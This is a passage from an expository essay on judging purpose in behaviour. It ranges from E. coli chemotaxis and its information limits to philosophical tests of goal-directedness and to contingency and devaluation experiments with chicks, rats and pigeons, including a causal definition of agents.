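Normal cells have trouble detecting a gradient when their receptors are nearly full. *Feedback between motion and sensation provides nonlinear boost in run-and-tumble navigation* puts the useful range for methyl-aspartate, an attractant similar to aspartate, between about 0.018 and 3 millimolar. Within that range, cells respond to proportional changes in concentration. Above it, adding attractant has little effect because most receptors are already occupied, and in simulations cells slow down as they approach a concentrated source. They slow down because they can no longer detect the gradient, but an observer might think they had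 lost interest in the food.

The cell also can't detect very gentle gradients. *Theory for the optimal detection of time-varying signals in cellular sensing systems* predicts that in the gentlest gradient *E. coli* can detect, the concentration changes by a factor of *e* over about a centimetre. Experiments agree fairly well, since cells can detect a concentration that rises by 0.1% a second, the rate they would meet swimming up such a gradient at ten micrometres a second.

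Climbing fast also conflicts with staying near the top. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise* calculates which response would gather cells most tightly around a peak in the long run, and finds that cells with this response would at first drift down the gradient. Cells that climb fastest at the start gather poorly around the peak. A response that compromises between the two closely matches the curve that Segall, Block and Berg measured. An observer who judges *E. coli* by either outcome alone will therefore think it less efficient than it could be, which makes it harder to say which quantity is its goal.

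### How much information the cell uses

Mattingly and colleagues showed in 2021 that a cell can climb a gradient with far less than one bit of information per run. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so one bit per run would be about enough for the cell to establish whether it is going up the gradient.

They counted only the information that flows from the concentration to the cell's behaviour. A cell's movements cause the changes in concentration it meets, so movements and changes would be correlated even if the cell ignored attractant. *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation* (2026) develops a theory of navigation that includes the flow of information in both directions.

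For gentle gradients, Mattingly and colleagues derived a limit on how fast a cell can climb with a given supply of information:

drift speed / swimming speed ≤ F × √(ln 2 × I / (12 × D))

I is the information rate in bits per second, and D measures how quickly Brownian motion turns the cell off course. F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the cell's pattern of running and tumbling. It is about 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, a cell with a quarter of the information rate can climb half as fast. A hundredth of a bit per second is enough for a cell to drift up the gradient at about 6% of its swimming speed.

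The researchers estimated how much information cells get by combining data on the movements of free-swimming cells with data on CheA's responses and random fluctuations in cells stuck to glass. The estimate was about 0.002 bits a second in the gentlest of their four gradients and 0.035 in the steepest. They also tracked cells for a combined total of more than 100,000 seconds in each gradient. The cells drifted at 66% of the maximum speed that their information allowed, give or take 5 percentage points. Most of the relevant information that reaches CheA evidently also reaches the motors.

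A hundredth of a bit of information about whether a cell is heading up or down the gradient is only enough to guess correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The cell climbs because it uses this slight advantage again and again. If its internal state represents even the direction it is swimming in, it does so very unreliably.

Berg and the physicist Edward Purcell argued in 1977 that bacteria sense chemicals almost as accurately as physics allows, given that molecules arrive at the receptors at random. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues tested this with aspartate at three concentrations in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), which *Nature Physics* published in 2026 under a different title. They calculated how much information an ideal cell could extract from the arriving molecules and compared it with how much CheA carries. In very gentle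 gradients, even at the most favourable concentration, CheA carried only about 1.4% of the information available to the ideal cell. The share rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered, mainly because a steeper gradient gave the ideal cell little extra information by that point.

Most of the loss comes from noise inside the cell. According to the 2021 figures, a one-second run straight up the steepest of the four gradients lowers CheA's activity by about 0.014. In the same second, activity typically changes by about 0.037 for no external reason. Mattingly and colleagues conclude that the cell's own machinery, not the physics of arriving molecules, limits its sensing. They don't know which constraints have kept evolution from improving that machinery.

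*E. coli* therefore makes good use of the information it collects, but it collects only a small part of what is available. By the square-root rule, a cell that collected all of it could climb very roughly three to eight times as fast. The commentary *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) responds to this result.

Independent measurements would help, but few exist. *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) describes a promising method that compares two motors on the same cell. Both motors respond to the same internal signal, so researchers can use what the motors' behaviour has in common to work out how much information reaches them, without measuring the input directly. The method agrees with the 2021 result in gentle gradients, but this is not independent support because the researchers chose the noise level in their model to match that result.

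*Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) questions whether a cell that uses information inefficiently must perform poorly. It describes a regime in which drift speed no longer depends on noise in the input, so a cell would not climb faster with a more accurate sensor. This may explain the poor sensing of *E. coli* if the cell does enough of its climbing in that regime.

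## Judging purpose from the path: feedback, persistence and plasticity

The mechanism of chemotaxis explains how *E. coli* climbs a gradient, but not whether it does so because of where the climb leads. Since the 1940s, scientists and philosophers have proposed tests for purposive behaviour based on an agent's path, what controls that path, or both. They wanted the tests to apply to both animals and machines, and most tried to avoid appealing to minds.

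### Feedback from the goal

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and a goal.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the agent stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock's behaviour doesn't count, because its hands move in an orderly way but towards no final condition. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, so they picked out a narrower class, teleological behaviour, which is controlled by negative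 feedback. The difference between the agent's present state and the goal, called the error, changes what the agent does next in a way that reduces the error. A homing torpedo, for example, steers by the sound of a ship, so it turns when the ship turns.

To test for negative feedback, an experimenter can alter the signals from the goal after the movement has begun and see whether the movement changes. A thermostat passes the test because warming its sensor with a hand turns the heating off, even though the room is cold. A snake striking at a frog fails the test because the strike ends before new visual information about the frog could reach the snake's muscles.

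The snake is an awkward case for the theory, since its strike is surely meant to catch the frog. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed such strikes as purposeful but not teleological. Yet they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signal from the goal must direct it at some time. The snake does see the frog before it strikes, but that signal only starts the movement and can't correct it.

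Feedback doesn't guarantee success either. A light-seeking machine that turns too far each time it corrects its course will swing more and more widely and miss the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand shakes more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

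Rosenblueth and colleagues looked for purpose only in active behaviour, where the agent itself supplies the energy. The test therefore doesn't apply to a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, because its energy comes from whoever pushed it up the side.

*E. coli* meets the feedback criterion only loosely. When Macnab and Koshland changed the concentration around swimming cells, the cells changed how often they tumbled. But the cell never measures its error, because a recent rise in concentration doesn't indicate how far away the source is. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the amoeba as an example of feedback without prediction, because it follows a source without predicting where the source will go, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is about to be. The bacterium does less than the amoeba because it can't turn towards the source.

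### Many routes to one outcome

Other writers put more weight on what the agent achieves. Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed agent adjusts its behaviour to its circumstances and would have behaved differently in different ones. Braithwaite proposed in 1953 that the mark of a goal is plasticity, the tendency to reach the same outcome under different conditions. Later writers usually pair plasticity with persistence, the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance.

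*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines plasticity and persistence without words like "goal" or "purpose". An agent is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is persistent if, when something disturbs it, it makes changes that keep it on a path to the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the agent had not compensated. An observer can test for plasticity by releasing the agent from many places, and for persistence by pushing it off course. The observer can run both tests without knowing how the agent works inside, but has to choose an outcome before starting.

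A torpedo does well on the tests of both plasticity and persistence. It can find the ship whether the crew launch it from the south or the west, and if noisy whales draw it off course, it turns back to the ship once they have gone. A thermostat brings a room to the set temperature from many colder starting temperatures, and restores that temperature after someone opens a window. *E. coli* passes both tests on average, though any one cell may well end up further from the source than it began.

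A ball in a bowl also passes the test of plasticity and persistence. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim and returns there after a nudge. A pendulum likewise returns to its resting position after a gust of wind. Most philosophers don't want to credit a ball with a goal, so they have seen this as a serious objection to any test based on these two properties alone.

Plasticity is a weak requirement in another way too. Lee and McShea point out that even an agent that wanders at random along a line or over a flat surface will eventually reach any given point, provided that nothing blocks or repels it. A goal-directed agent therefore differs from a random walker in how long its path is.

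### Parts that compensate for one another

The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude the ball by looking at how the system works. Tugby's *Teleology* sets out Nagel's conditions. The observer first divides the system into parts, each with various possible states. For a heated room, these might be the air, which can be warmer or colder, and the boiler, which can be on or off. The observer then considers a change in one part that would take the system out of its goal state if the other parts stayed as they were. For example, the room will get too cold if the air cools while the boiler stays off. Nagel calls the system "directively organised" if the other parts change in a way that keeps it in the goal state or returns it there.

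The ball still qualifies, because pushing it up the side produces a force that returns it. Nagel therefore added that the states of the parts must be independent, meaning that the state of one part must not by itself fix the states of the others at the same moment. His example was the governor of a steam engine, a device whose arms spread as the engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed. The ball's height on the side fixes the restoring force, so a ball held two centimetres up cannot have the restoring force it would have at one.

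To test for independence, an experimenter disconnects the parts and checks whether every combination of states is possible. *E. coli* passes this test. The mutants that swim well but don't respond to attractants show that the concentration outside a cell doesn't determine what its motors do unless the chain of proteins between them is working.

| System | Do signals from the goal correct the movement? | Does it reach the outcome from many starts and after pushes? | Are the compensating parts independent? |
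|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No, its movement is passive | Yes, inside the bowl | No |
| Homing torpedo | Yes | Yes, within range of the sound | Yes |
| Thermostat and heating | Yes | Yes, within the power of the boiler | Yes |
| *E. coli* | Yes, but without measuring the distance | On average, over many moves | Yes |

McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, objects that Nagel needs a distinction between lawlike and nonlawlike processes, and that there is no principled way to draw it. The governor obeys the laws of nature just as the ball does. Nagel could accept this and still point out that no law connects the governor's arms to the engine once someone has unhitched them. But the ball can be separated from its restoring force too. On a flat table it can be anywhere without any force pulling it back, so only the bowl links its position to the restoring force.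 Whether the ball passes Nagel's test therefore depends on whether we count the bowl as part of the system or as a fixed condition. Nagel seems to have had similar doubts. In a passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he calls it an open question whether the difference between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis.

A simpler reply is to accept that the ball has a goal. Nagel already held that directive organisation comes in degrees, depending on the range of changes for which a system can compensate. The ball compensates only inside its bowl, and won't return if someone puts it on the floor. On this view it has a goal to a very small degree, and the torpedo to a much larger one. Tugby suspects that Rosenblueth and Wiener would have agreed, because in 1950 they were willing to treat a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as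 purposeful. The drawback is that nearly everything that settles into an equilibrium then has a goal, so we learn very little from being told that a system has one unless we also know to what degree.

### Goals that are missing or out of reach

Other objections concern agents that have goals but fail the tests. In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. Neither exists, so neither can send the searcher the signals that negative feedback from the goal requires.

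One reply is that the searcher compares the present situation with an inner representation of the goal, so the feedback doesn't have to come from the goal itself. This works for people, but as Tugby notes, it is hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally have such representations.

In a bacterium, a sign of the goal can provide feedback when the goal itself is absent, without any need for representations. The cells that Lee and McShea studied climbed a gradient of methyl-aspartate, an attractant they cannot metabolise. If their goal was food, there was none, but the attractant still guided them because in nature it usually accompanies something useful. But if their goal was simply a higher concentration of attractant, nothing was missing. The feedback test gives the same result either way, so it can't show which description is right.

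Agents that fail cause a similar difficulty. If the evidence for a goal is that agents of this kind have reached it by several routes, an agent that never reaches it provides no evidence. Tugby discusses Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Asking what the cat would do if a mouse appeared doesn't settle what it is waiting for, because it would also pursue a bowl of cream if one appeared, and that doesn't mean it was crouching there for cream. And if its owner would offer it salmon just as the mouse came out, the cat would ignore the mouse it had been waiting for. The claim that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, unless something interfered, is trivially true if interference means anything that stops the cat catching the mouse.

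Douglas Ehring gives the example of a bird of prey that always misses slightly and only wounds its victims. If we judged its goal by its path, we would conclude that it aims to wound.

Tugby suspects that no list of conditionals about what an agent would do in different circumstances will ever be equivalent to having a goal. He explores the idea that goal-directedness is instead a real power of the agent, which explains why any of these conditionals are true. On this view, a failing agent could still have a definite goal. But an experimenter who accepted this would still have to work out which goal it was by watching what the agent does in different conditions. This is easier with *E. coli* than with the cat, because the experimenter can put thousands of similar cells into any gradient and average the results.

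Ehring also argued in 1984 that Nagel's account can't allow for impossible goals, since it requires that the system be able to reach the goal by adjusting its parts. Suppose a filter lets attractant through but holds bacteria back. The cells that gather at the filter can't reach the source, but a defender of Nagel can say that they would if the filter weren't there. This reply doesn't help with someone trying to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using only ruler and compasses, because that is provably impossible under any circumstances. Tugby admits that his own account may not handle such cases either. Such cases seem to require an agent that can represent something impossible, so they count against Nagel's conditions as a definition of having a goal more than as a test for simple agents.

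### A program inside or a field outside

Mayr's answer to the ball was that it lacks a program. In his terms, behaviour is teleonomic if an internal program directs it, and teleomatic if natural laws alone produce the result. This gives the verdict most people want on the ball, but an observer can't apply the test to a path, because two agents could follow identical paths when only one of them has a program. The observer would have to look inside them and decide what counts as a program, which is no easier than deciding what counts as a goal. McShea adds that DNA, the program Mayr had in mind, doesn't really work like a program.

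In McShea's field theory, by contrast, a goal-directed agent moves within a larger external field that directs it and remains stable for a long time compared with the agent's movements. Sea turtles apparently learn the earth's magnetic field at the beach where they hatch, and as adults they use it to find their way back from hundreds of miles away. If a current carries a turtle off course, the turtle can correct its heading because the field is present there too. The turtle's brain is essential, but McShea argues that by itself it contains no information about where the turtle is or which way the beach lies. For the torpedo, the field is the sound spreading from the ship, and for the bacterium, it is the chemical gradient.

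The theory explains well how persistence and plasticity are possible, because an agent that has drifted somewhere new needs information from outside itself about where it is. The theory is less convincing about what the goal is. Yamaguchi's fed and starved worms pursued different outcomes in the same temperature gradient, so the field can't have determined which one they pursued.

The theory also applies very broadly. McShea uses it to argue that most large-scale evolutionary trends, such as any that natural selection drives towards larger bodies, are goal-directed to some degree, though he doesn't mean that anything intends them. He can accept this result because he doesn't offer field theory as a definition, but it means that something can have a goal in his sense without being an agent.

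### Measuring persistence

Lee and McShea postponed the search for a definition and measured the persistence and plasticity of agents that most people already agree are goal-directed.

Their measure of persistence doesn't require anyone to push the agent. A push only leaves the agent somewhere new, so they ask how strongly it tends to move towards the goal from wherever it happens to be. The observer divides the path into moves and counts those that end nearer the goal:

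P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here P is persistence, G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the share of moves that would go towards the goal by chance. An agent that always moves towards the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. On an open line R is 0.5, so the walker from earlier sections, which steps towards its goal four times in five, scores (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

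R depends on the surroundings. If an agent can move only along the lines of a grid and the goal is straight ahead, one of its four possible moves brings it closer, so R is 0.25. In some corners every possible move brings it closer, so R is 1 and persistence is undefined, because the agent has no way to show a preference.

The score can also vary from place to place. For example, someone who can smell a pizza only from within ten metres will search at random beyond that. Lee and McShea therefore calculate the score separately for bands at different distances.

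The *E. coli* data came from recordings of cells in a narrow channel, with methyl-aspartate rising steadily towards one end. The analysis used only each cell's position along the gradient, recorded every half second, and excluded tracks shorter than two seconds. This gave about 265,000 moves, which were divided into eleven bands.

In the nine middle bands, persistence was between 0.03 and 0.05. A typical score of 0.04 means that 52% of moves went up the gradient and 48% went down it. The score was about zero in the band nearest the source and 0.16 in the narrow band furthest from it. Lee and McShea attribute both differences to sampling. Near the top of the recorded area, cells swimming up soon leave it, so their tracks are more likely to be too short to keep. At the bottom, the same happens to cells swimming down. This explanation is plausible because it predicts errors in opposite directions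 at the two ends, which is what they found.

An observer would need to watch a single cell make about 2,500 moves, or swim for about 20 minutes, before a preference of 52 to 48 differed from chance by two standard deviations, even if each move were independent of the last.

### Measuring plasticity

Lee and McShea measure plasticity by comparing the agent with a perfect one, which heads straight for the goal, so the length of its path equals its starting distance from the goal. They plot path length against starting distance for many journeys, fit a straight line, and divide 1 by its slope. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds two centimetres to the path, the slope is 2 and plasticity is 0.5.

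The bacteria had no natural finishing point, so Lee and McShea chose one. They drew an imaginary line across the channel and took the cells that began within a certain distance below it and later reached it. The slope of median path length against starting distance was about 1.40, which gives a plasticity of 0.714. With a second line nearer the source, the slope was 1.99 and the plasticity was 0.502.

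These scores are surprisingly high for cells with a persistence of 0.04. A walker that takes equal steps in one dimension, and steps towards its goal 52% of the time, travels on average 25 times its starting distance to reach the goal. With averages in place of medians, its plasticity would also be 0.04. Most of the gap probably comes from counting only the cells that reached the line while the camera was following them. Lee and McShea acknowledge that this favours short paths, but see no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope.

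A mutant that can't do chemotaxis and hardly ever tumbles, like the one Berg and Brown tracked, would score close to 1 for plasticity and close to 0 for persistence. About half of these mutants would swim away from the line and drop out of the data. The rest would cross it almost directly, so their paths along the channel would be about as long as their starting distances. The bacterial plasticity scores are therefore poor evidence that the cells were heading anywhere, while the persistence scores, which include moves in both directions, are much better evidence.

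### A bacterium and a person

Lee and McShea also tested a person. They hid a heat source beneath a metal plate marked with a grid of 17 by 9 units, each about 2.5 centimetres. The person began at the centre and felt for the source with one finger, moving only along the grid lines. Lee and McShea repeated the test 40 times with the source in different places.

On average, the person first felt the heat from about four units away. Within that distance, persistence was between 0.39 and 0.47. For example, of the 136 moves that began between one and two units from the source, 89 went towards it, or 65%. Chance would have produced 38%, so persistence was (0.65 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.44. Further out, as far as 12 units, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.26. It was above zero even where the person could feel nothing, probably because someone who can see the edge of the plate turns back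 towards unexplored areas, which more often contain the source. Beyond 12 units there were too few moves for the scores to be reliable.

The person's plasticity was only 0.176, because each extra unit of starting distance added almost six steps, much of it blind searching. The grid also made a perfect score impossible in most directions. A source three units across and four units up is five units away in a straight line, but the shortest route along the grid takes seven steps, so even someone who knew where the source was would score only about 0.71 in that direction.

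The person therefore scored higher than the bacteria on persistence and lower on plasticity, but Lee and McShea decline to rank the two. Both scores depend on the surroundings as much as on the agent, and the two tests differed in the signal, the space, the rules of movement, and the use of many cells but only one person. Putting both in the same gradient would not make the comparison fair because, as Lee and McShea remark, a person immersed in methyl-aspartate solution would be more concerned about drowning. A fair comparison would need two tasks that were alike in the ways that matter to each species.

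They conclude from the scores that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since an agent can be high on one and low on the other. The person's rising persistence near the heat supports the first conclusion fairly well. The bacterial data support the second only weakly, given how the plasticity scores arose, and their thought experiment is more persuasive. In it, one person keeps a goal constantly in mind but zigzags so finely that almost every move brings only a little progress. Another mostly makes small random movements but occasionally goes straight towards the goal in a long burst. The first person has high persistence and low plasticity, and the second has the reverse.

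Neither measure can establish that an agent has a goal, and Lee and McShea don't claim that it can. They set no minimum score for goal-directedness. Any threshold low enough to include *E. coli*, which scores 0.04, would also include a ball in a bowl of thick syrup, which rolls straight to the bottom without overshooting and scores 1 on both measures. In a dry bowl, the same ball would roll back and forth, making nearly as many moves away from the bottom as towards it, so its persistence would be close to zero.

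The observer also has to know the goal in advance to tell which moves are towards it. The measures assume that the goal is outside the agent, stays roughly in place and attracts the agent, and that the agent doesn't change along the way. They can't score a rabbit's flight from a fox, and they would give a misleading average for an animal that grew hungry halfway through. Even when all the assumptions hold, a score doesn't show that the observer has named the right goal. The walker's steps towards B would score just as well as steps away from A. Lee and McShea placed their first finishing line for the bacteria arbitrarily, and the cells still received a plasticity score for reaching it.

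## Judging purpose by changing what movement achieves

A ball rolling through syrup can score perfectly on persistence and plasticity because those measures record where something goes, not why. A stricter criterion is whether behaviour occurs because of the outcome it brings about. If it does, the behaviour should change when it no longer brings about that outcome, or when the outcome loses its value to the agent.

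Someone who presses the button for a lift, for example, should stop if they learn that the lift comes just as soon without it. The contingency has then gone, meaning that the outcome no longer depends on what the agent does. They should also stop if they no longer want to go up, because pressing still brings the lift but the lift is worth nothing to them. A person who keeps pressing in both cases is probably doing it out of habit.

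An agent cannot respond to a change it has had no chance to discover, so a fair test must give it time to learn. The amount of time matters a good deal.

### Chicks in a looking-glass runway

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks in a runway. Photocells followed each chick's shadow, and a motor moved the food cup in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so the gap grew by a centimetre for every centimetre they walked towards the cup and shrank by the same amount when they walked away. These chicks had to walk away from the food to reach it, as in Lewis Carroll's looking-glass world.

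For the other 20 chicks, the controls, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so walking towards it still worked but took twice as long. In each group of 20, ten chicks saw only the cup move, and the other ten were inside a long box whose walls moved with the cup.

The chicks started learning to eat from the cup at four days old, and the cup stayed still during this training. They then had ten trials a day for ten days, with up to a minute in each to reach the food. They began 7.6 centimetres from the cup and moved to a more distant starting point after four successes in a row.

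| What moved | Controls: trials successful | Looking-glass chicks: trials successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 99% | 35% |
| Cup and surroundings | 94% | 22% |

Some of the looking-glass chicks chased the cup so fast that they slipped and fell, so slowness or lack of interest does not explain their difficulty. When Hershberger switched off the motor on the last day, all four groups reached the food on at least 96% of trials. The controls coped easily with a moving cup, so movement alone was not the problem.

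The chicks learned surprisingly little from ten days of failure. Half of those in the moving box never succeeded four times in a row, even from the closest starting point. Nearly all of those that saw only the cup move did learn for a while. They headed for a piece of glitter tape on the wall that marked where chick and cup would meet. But then they began turning to the cup before they reached the tape, which sent the cup away again, and they spent most of their later trials chasing it up and down the runway.

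One chick in the moving box did much better, failing only 6 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the wall with its head up until the tape above the cup was straight in front of it, then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did, but it soon stopped and went back to sidestepping.

Hershberger took these results as support for the psychologist William Powers's theory that animals act to control what they perceive. On this theory, the chick selects an object to bring closer, and its legs automatically move to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. In the looking-glass runway, the same response increases the difference, so the chick keeps chasing the object as it gets farther away.

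Hershberger interpreted the chicks as having a goal all along. By the stricter criterion, most of them were not walking purposively, because they kept walking towards the food for days after walking had stopped bringing it closer. Both views can be right, since a chick can want food even if its walking does not depend on whether walking gets it food.

### Rats and levers

Psychologists have developed these tests furthest with rats that press a lever for food. They can express the contingency as a difference between two probabilities:

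contingency = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose food arrives with probability 0.05 in any second when the rat presses, and never otherwise, so the contingency is 0.05. An experimenter can degrade it to zero by also delivering food with the same probability in the seconds when the rat doesn't press. If food arrives *only* in those seconds, the contingency is −0.05. Psychologists call this last arrangement an omission schedule, and Hershberger's runway worked in much the same way.

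Degradation is a revealing test because food is still just as likely to follow a press as before. If rewards simply strengthened whatever the animal had just done, the rat should keep pressing. But in 1980, Lynn Hammond found that thirsty rats pressed much less once water was equally likely with and without a press.

The free water might just have made the rats less thirsty, or kept them busy drinking. Later experimenters dealt with this by training rats to earn two different foods with two different actions, then giving them one of the foods for free. The rats cut back mainly on the action that earned the free food, whereas general fullness should have reduced both actions.

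In an experiment published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson changed the value of the outcome instead. Rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind whatever they did. The experimenters then repeatedly made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds. When the lever came back, now producing no pellets, rats pressed it less if illness had followed the pellets they used to earn than if it had followed the free ones.

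Both groups had been ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference. The taste of the pellets can't explain it either, because the rats got no pellets during the test. The rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced these pellets and that these pellets were bad.

Adams reported a year later that this depends on how much training the rats have had. Rats that had earned about 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had earned about 500 kept pressing. Lever pressing can therefore start as purposive behaviour and become a habit, and an observer who watched only the rat's paw wouldn't see the change.

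A rat may also keep pressing a lever because it hasn't found out that it dislikes the food. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes an experiment by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and the experimenters then made them ill. When the rats returned to the lever, they at first pressed as vigorously as before. They stopped once they had encountered the solution again and shown their aversion to it. Butterfill argues that if a mere association controlled the pressing, the aversion should have suppressed it from the start. On his account, the rats were still trying to get something they didn't yet know they disliked.

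The early pressing is weaker evidence than this suggests, because an older theory also predicts that the rat will keep pressing. On that theory, reward strengthens a link between the sight of the lever and the act of pressing, and the link includes nothing about sugar. The results of the controlled versions are harder to explain with that theory, because rats that tasted the solution again away from the lever then pressed less, even though the lever delivered nothing. Tasting the food again also makes sense of the 1981 result, since Adams and Dickinson's rats had several bouts of illness and so had tasted the bad pellets again before the test.

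Passing both tests shows that a rat's pressing depends on what it achieves, but not that the rat reasons about what to do. According to de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, associative accounts can capture the psychology of belief and desire if the associations link actions with their outcomes. In some of these accounts the thought of the food calls up the action that used to produce it, and in others the thought of the action calls up the food. The tests leave open how the rat's brain makes pressing depend on its outcome, so Butterfill's contrast between association and purpose is probably too sharp.

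### Beliefs and desires as conditions

In 1990, Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed that an animal's action is intentional only if it results rationally from a belief about what the action will achieve and a desire for that result. Experimenters can test for the belief by changing whether the action produces the result, and for the desire by changing how much the animal values the result. A moderately trained rat's lever-pressing meets both conditions. Hershberger's results count against the belief in chicks approaching food, even though their approach looks at least as purposeful to most people.

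Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that a belief may persist despite some contrary evidence. Hershberger's chicks reached the food on about 30% of trials, and perhaps this was enough to maintain their belief that they could get food by approaching it.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied with one pigeon's record on an omission schedule. A small visual stimulus had always signalled food, so the pigeon pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. Over several trials the pigeon gradually stopped pecking, and the food returned. It then started pecking again and lost the food again, completing two of these cycles in 40 trials.

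Pecking revived when *not* pecking had brought food, whereas on Allen and Bekoff's account it should revive when pecking has brought food. Heyes and Dickinson explain that the stimulus attracts pecks whenever it is followed by food, whatever the pigeon did to get the food. This explains the pigeon well but fits the chicks less well, because those that had learned to head for the tape got worse only once, and Hershberger thought they were torn between the tape and the cup.

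Heyes and Dickinson also concede that their tests can miss real intentions. Thirst makes rats work harder for sugar solution than for dry food only if they have previously consumed both while thirsty. Rats without that experience may fail the test even if their pressing is intentional. A negative result is therefore convincing only when the experimenter has good reason to think that the animal has learned what it needs to know.

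### A causal definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the contingency test into a definition of an agent: a system that would change its policy (what it does in each situation) if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops water well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

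0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the side it chose only a quarter of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should choose left in order to slip right. The looking-glass runway reverses the effect of movement in the same way.

The mouse must also be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the squares repeatedly, so that it can learn from earlier rounds. A single unannounced change shows nothing, because even a perfect agent could not adjust to it.

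They then separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means. Suppose the experimenters deliver the cheese at random, so that the mouse's position no longer matters, and then change the ice again. A mouse that ignores this change cared about its position only because of the cheese. If it still adjusts, it wants to be on a particular side regardless of the cheese. The experimenters can also make the mouse's choices have no effect at all. If its policy still changes when the cheese moves, something other than the consequences of its choices must be changing it.

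Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, a procedure based on these checks correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system. One assumption is that agents choose the best policy available to them after any change. Most of Hershberger's chicks would violate it, as would a rat with a strong habit. The definition itself requires less, but for a real animal it must still specify how long the animal may take to adapt.

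By this definition, a thermostat on its own is not an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch it on whenever the room is cold and make the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reward, which stop adapting when training ends.

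### Reacting, predicting and working backwards

An agent might adapt to new consequences by trying actions until one works, or by predicting what each action would do. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, classify behaviour by this difference. They work within active inference, a theory in which agents act to make their sensations match the predictions of their model of the world.

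They define reactive behaviour as responding to a stimulus or maintaining a set value without anticipating the results of the action. In "sentient" behaviour, the agent chooses between actions by predicting what it would sense after each one. They use "sentient" in this technical sense and leave open whether such an agent feels anything. In intentional behaviour, the agent starts from a particular end state and works backwards to find a way there, ruling out moves that would make that state unreachable. Their examples are a thermostat for reactive behaviour, perhaps insects for sentient and perhaps mammals for intentional.

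This classification gives different results from the contingency test. Suppose an animal keeps a table of how well each action has turned out in each situation, and always picks the action with the best record. Friston and colleagues would call its behaviour reactive, because it only looks up the answer. Yet it updates the table as it learns, so it will eventually change its behaviour if its actions start to have different effects, which is all that Kenton and colleagues require. Devaluation would distinguish it from an animal that predicts the outcomes of its actions. If the animal learns elsewhere that the food has gone bad, its table still lists pressing as a good action until a press turns out badly.

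Friston and colleagues mostly support their categories with simulations. These show that an agent planning backwards can solve problems that an agent looking only a little way ahead cannot, such as a harder version of the video game Pong. The simulations don't show which animals plan backwards, and the remarks about insects and mammals are suggestions.

### What a bacterium would do

*E. coli* would probably do better than the chicks in the looking-glass runway. Suppose a device tracks a swimming cell and moves the whole gradient in the same direction, twice as far. When the cell swims away from the source, the source gets closer, the concentration around the cell rises, and the run gets longer. When the cell swims towards the source, the concentration falls and the run has its usual length. The cell therefore drifts away from the source's original position and reaches the source as quickly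 as it would if the gradient stayed still.

The bacterium succeeds because it never uses the direction of the food. It tumbles less when the concentration has just risen, and this policy, in Kenton and colleagues' sense, stays the same after the reversal. An observer who recorded only which way the cell swam would see it adapt, but it would be odd to conclude that it is more purposive than the chick.

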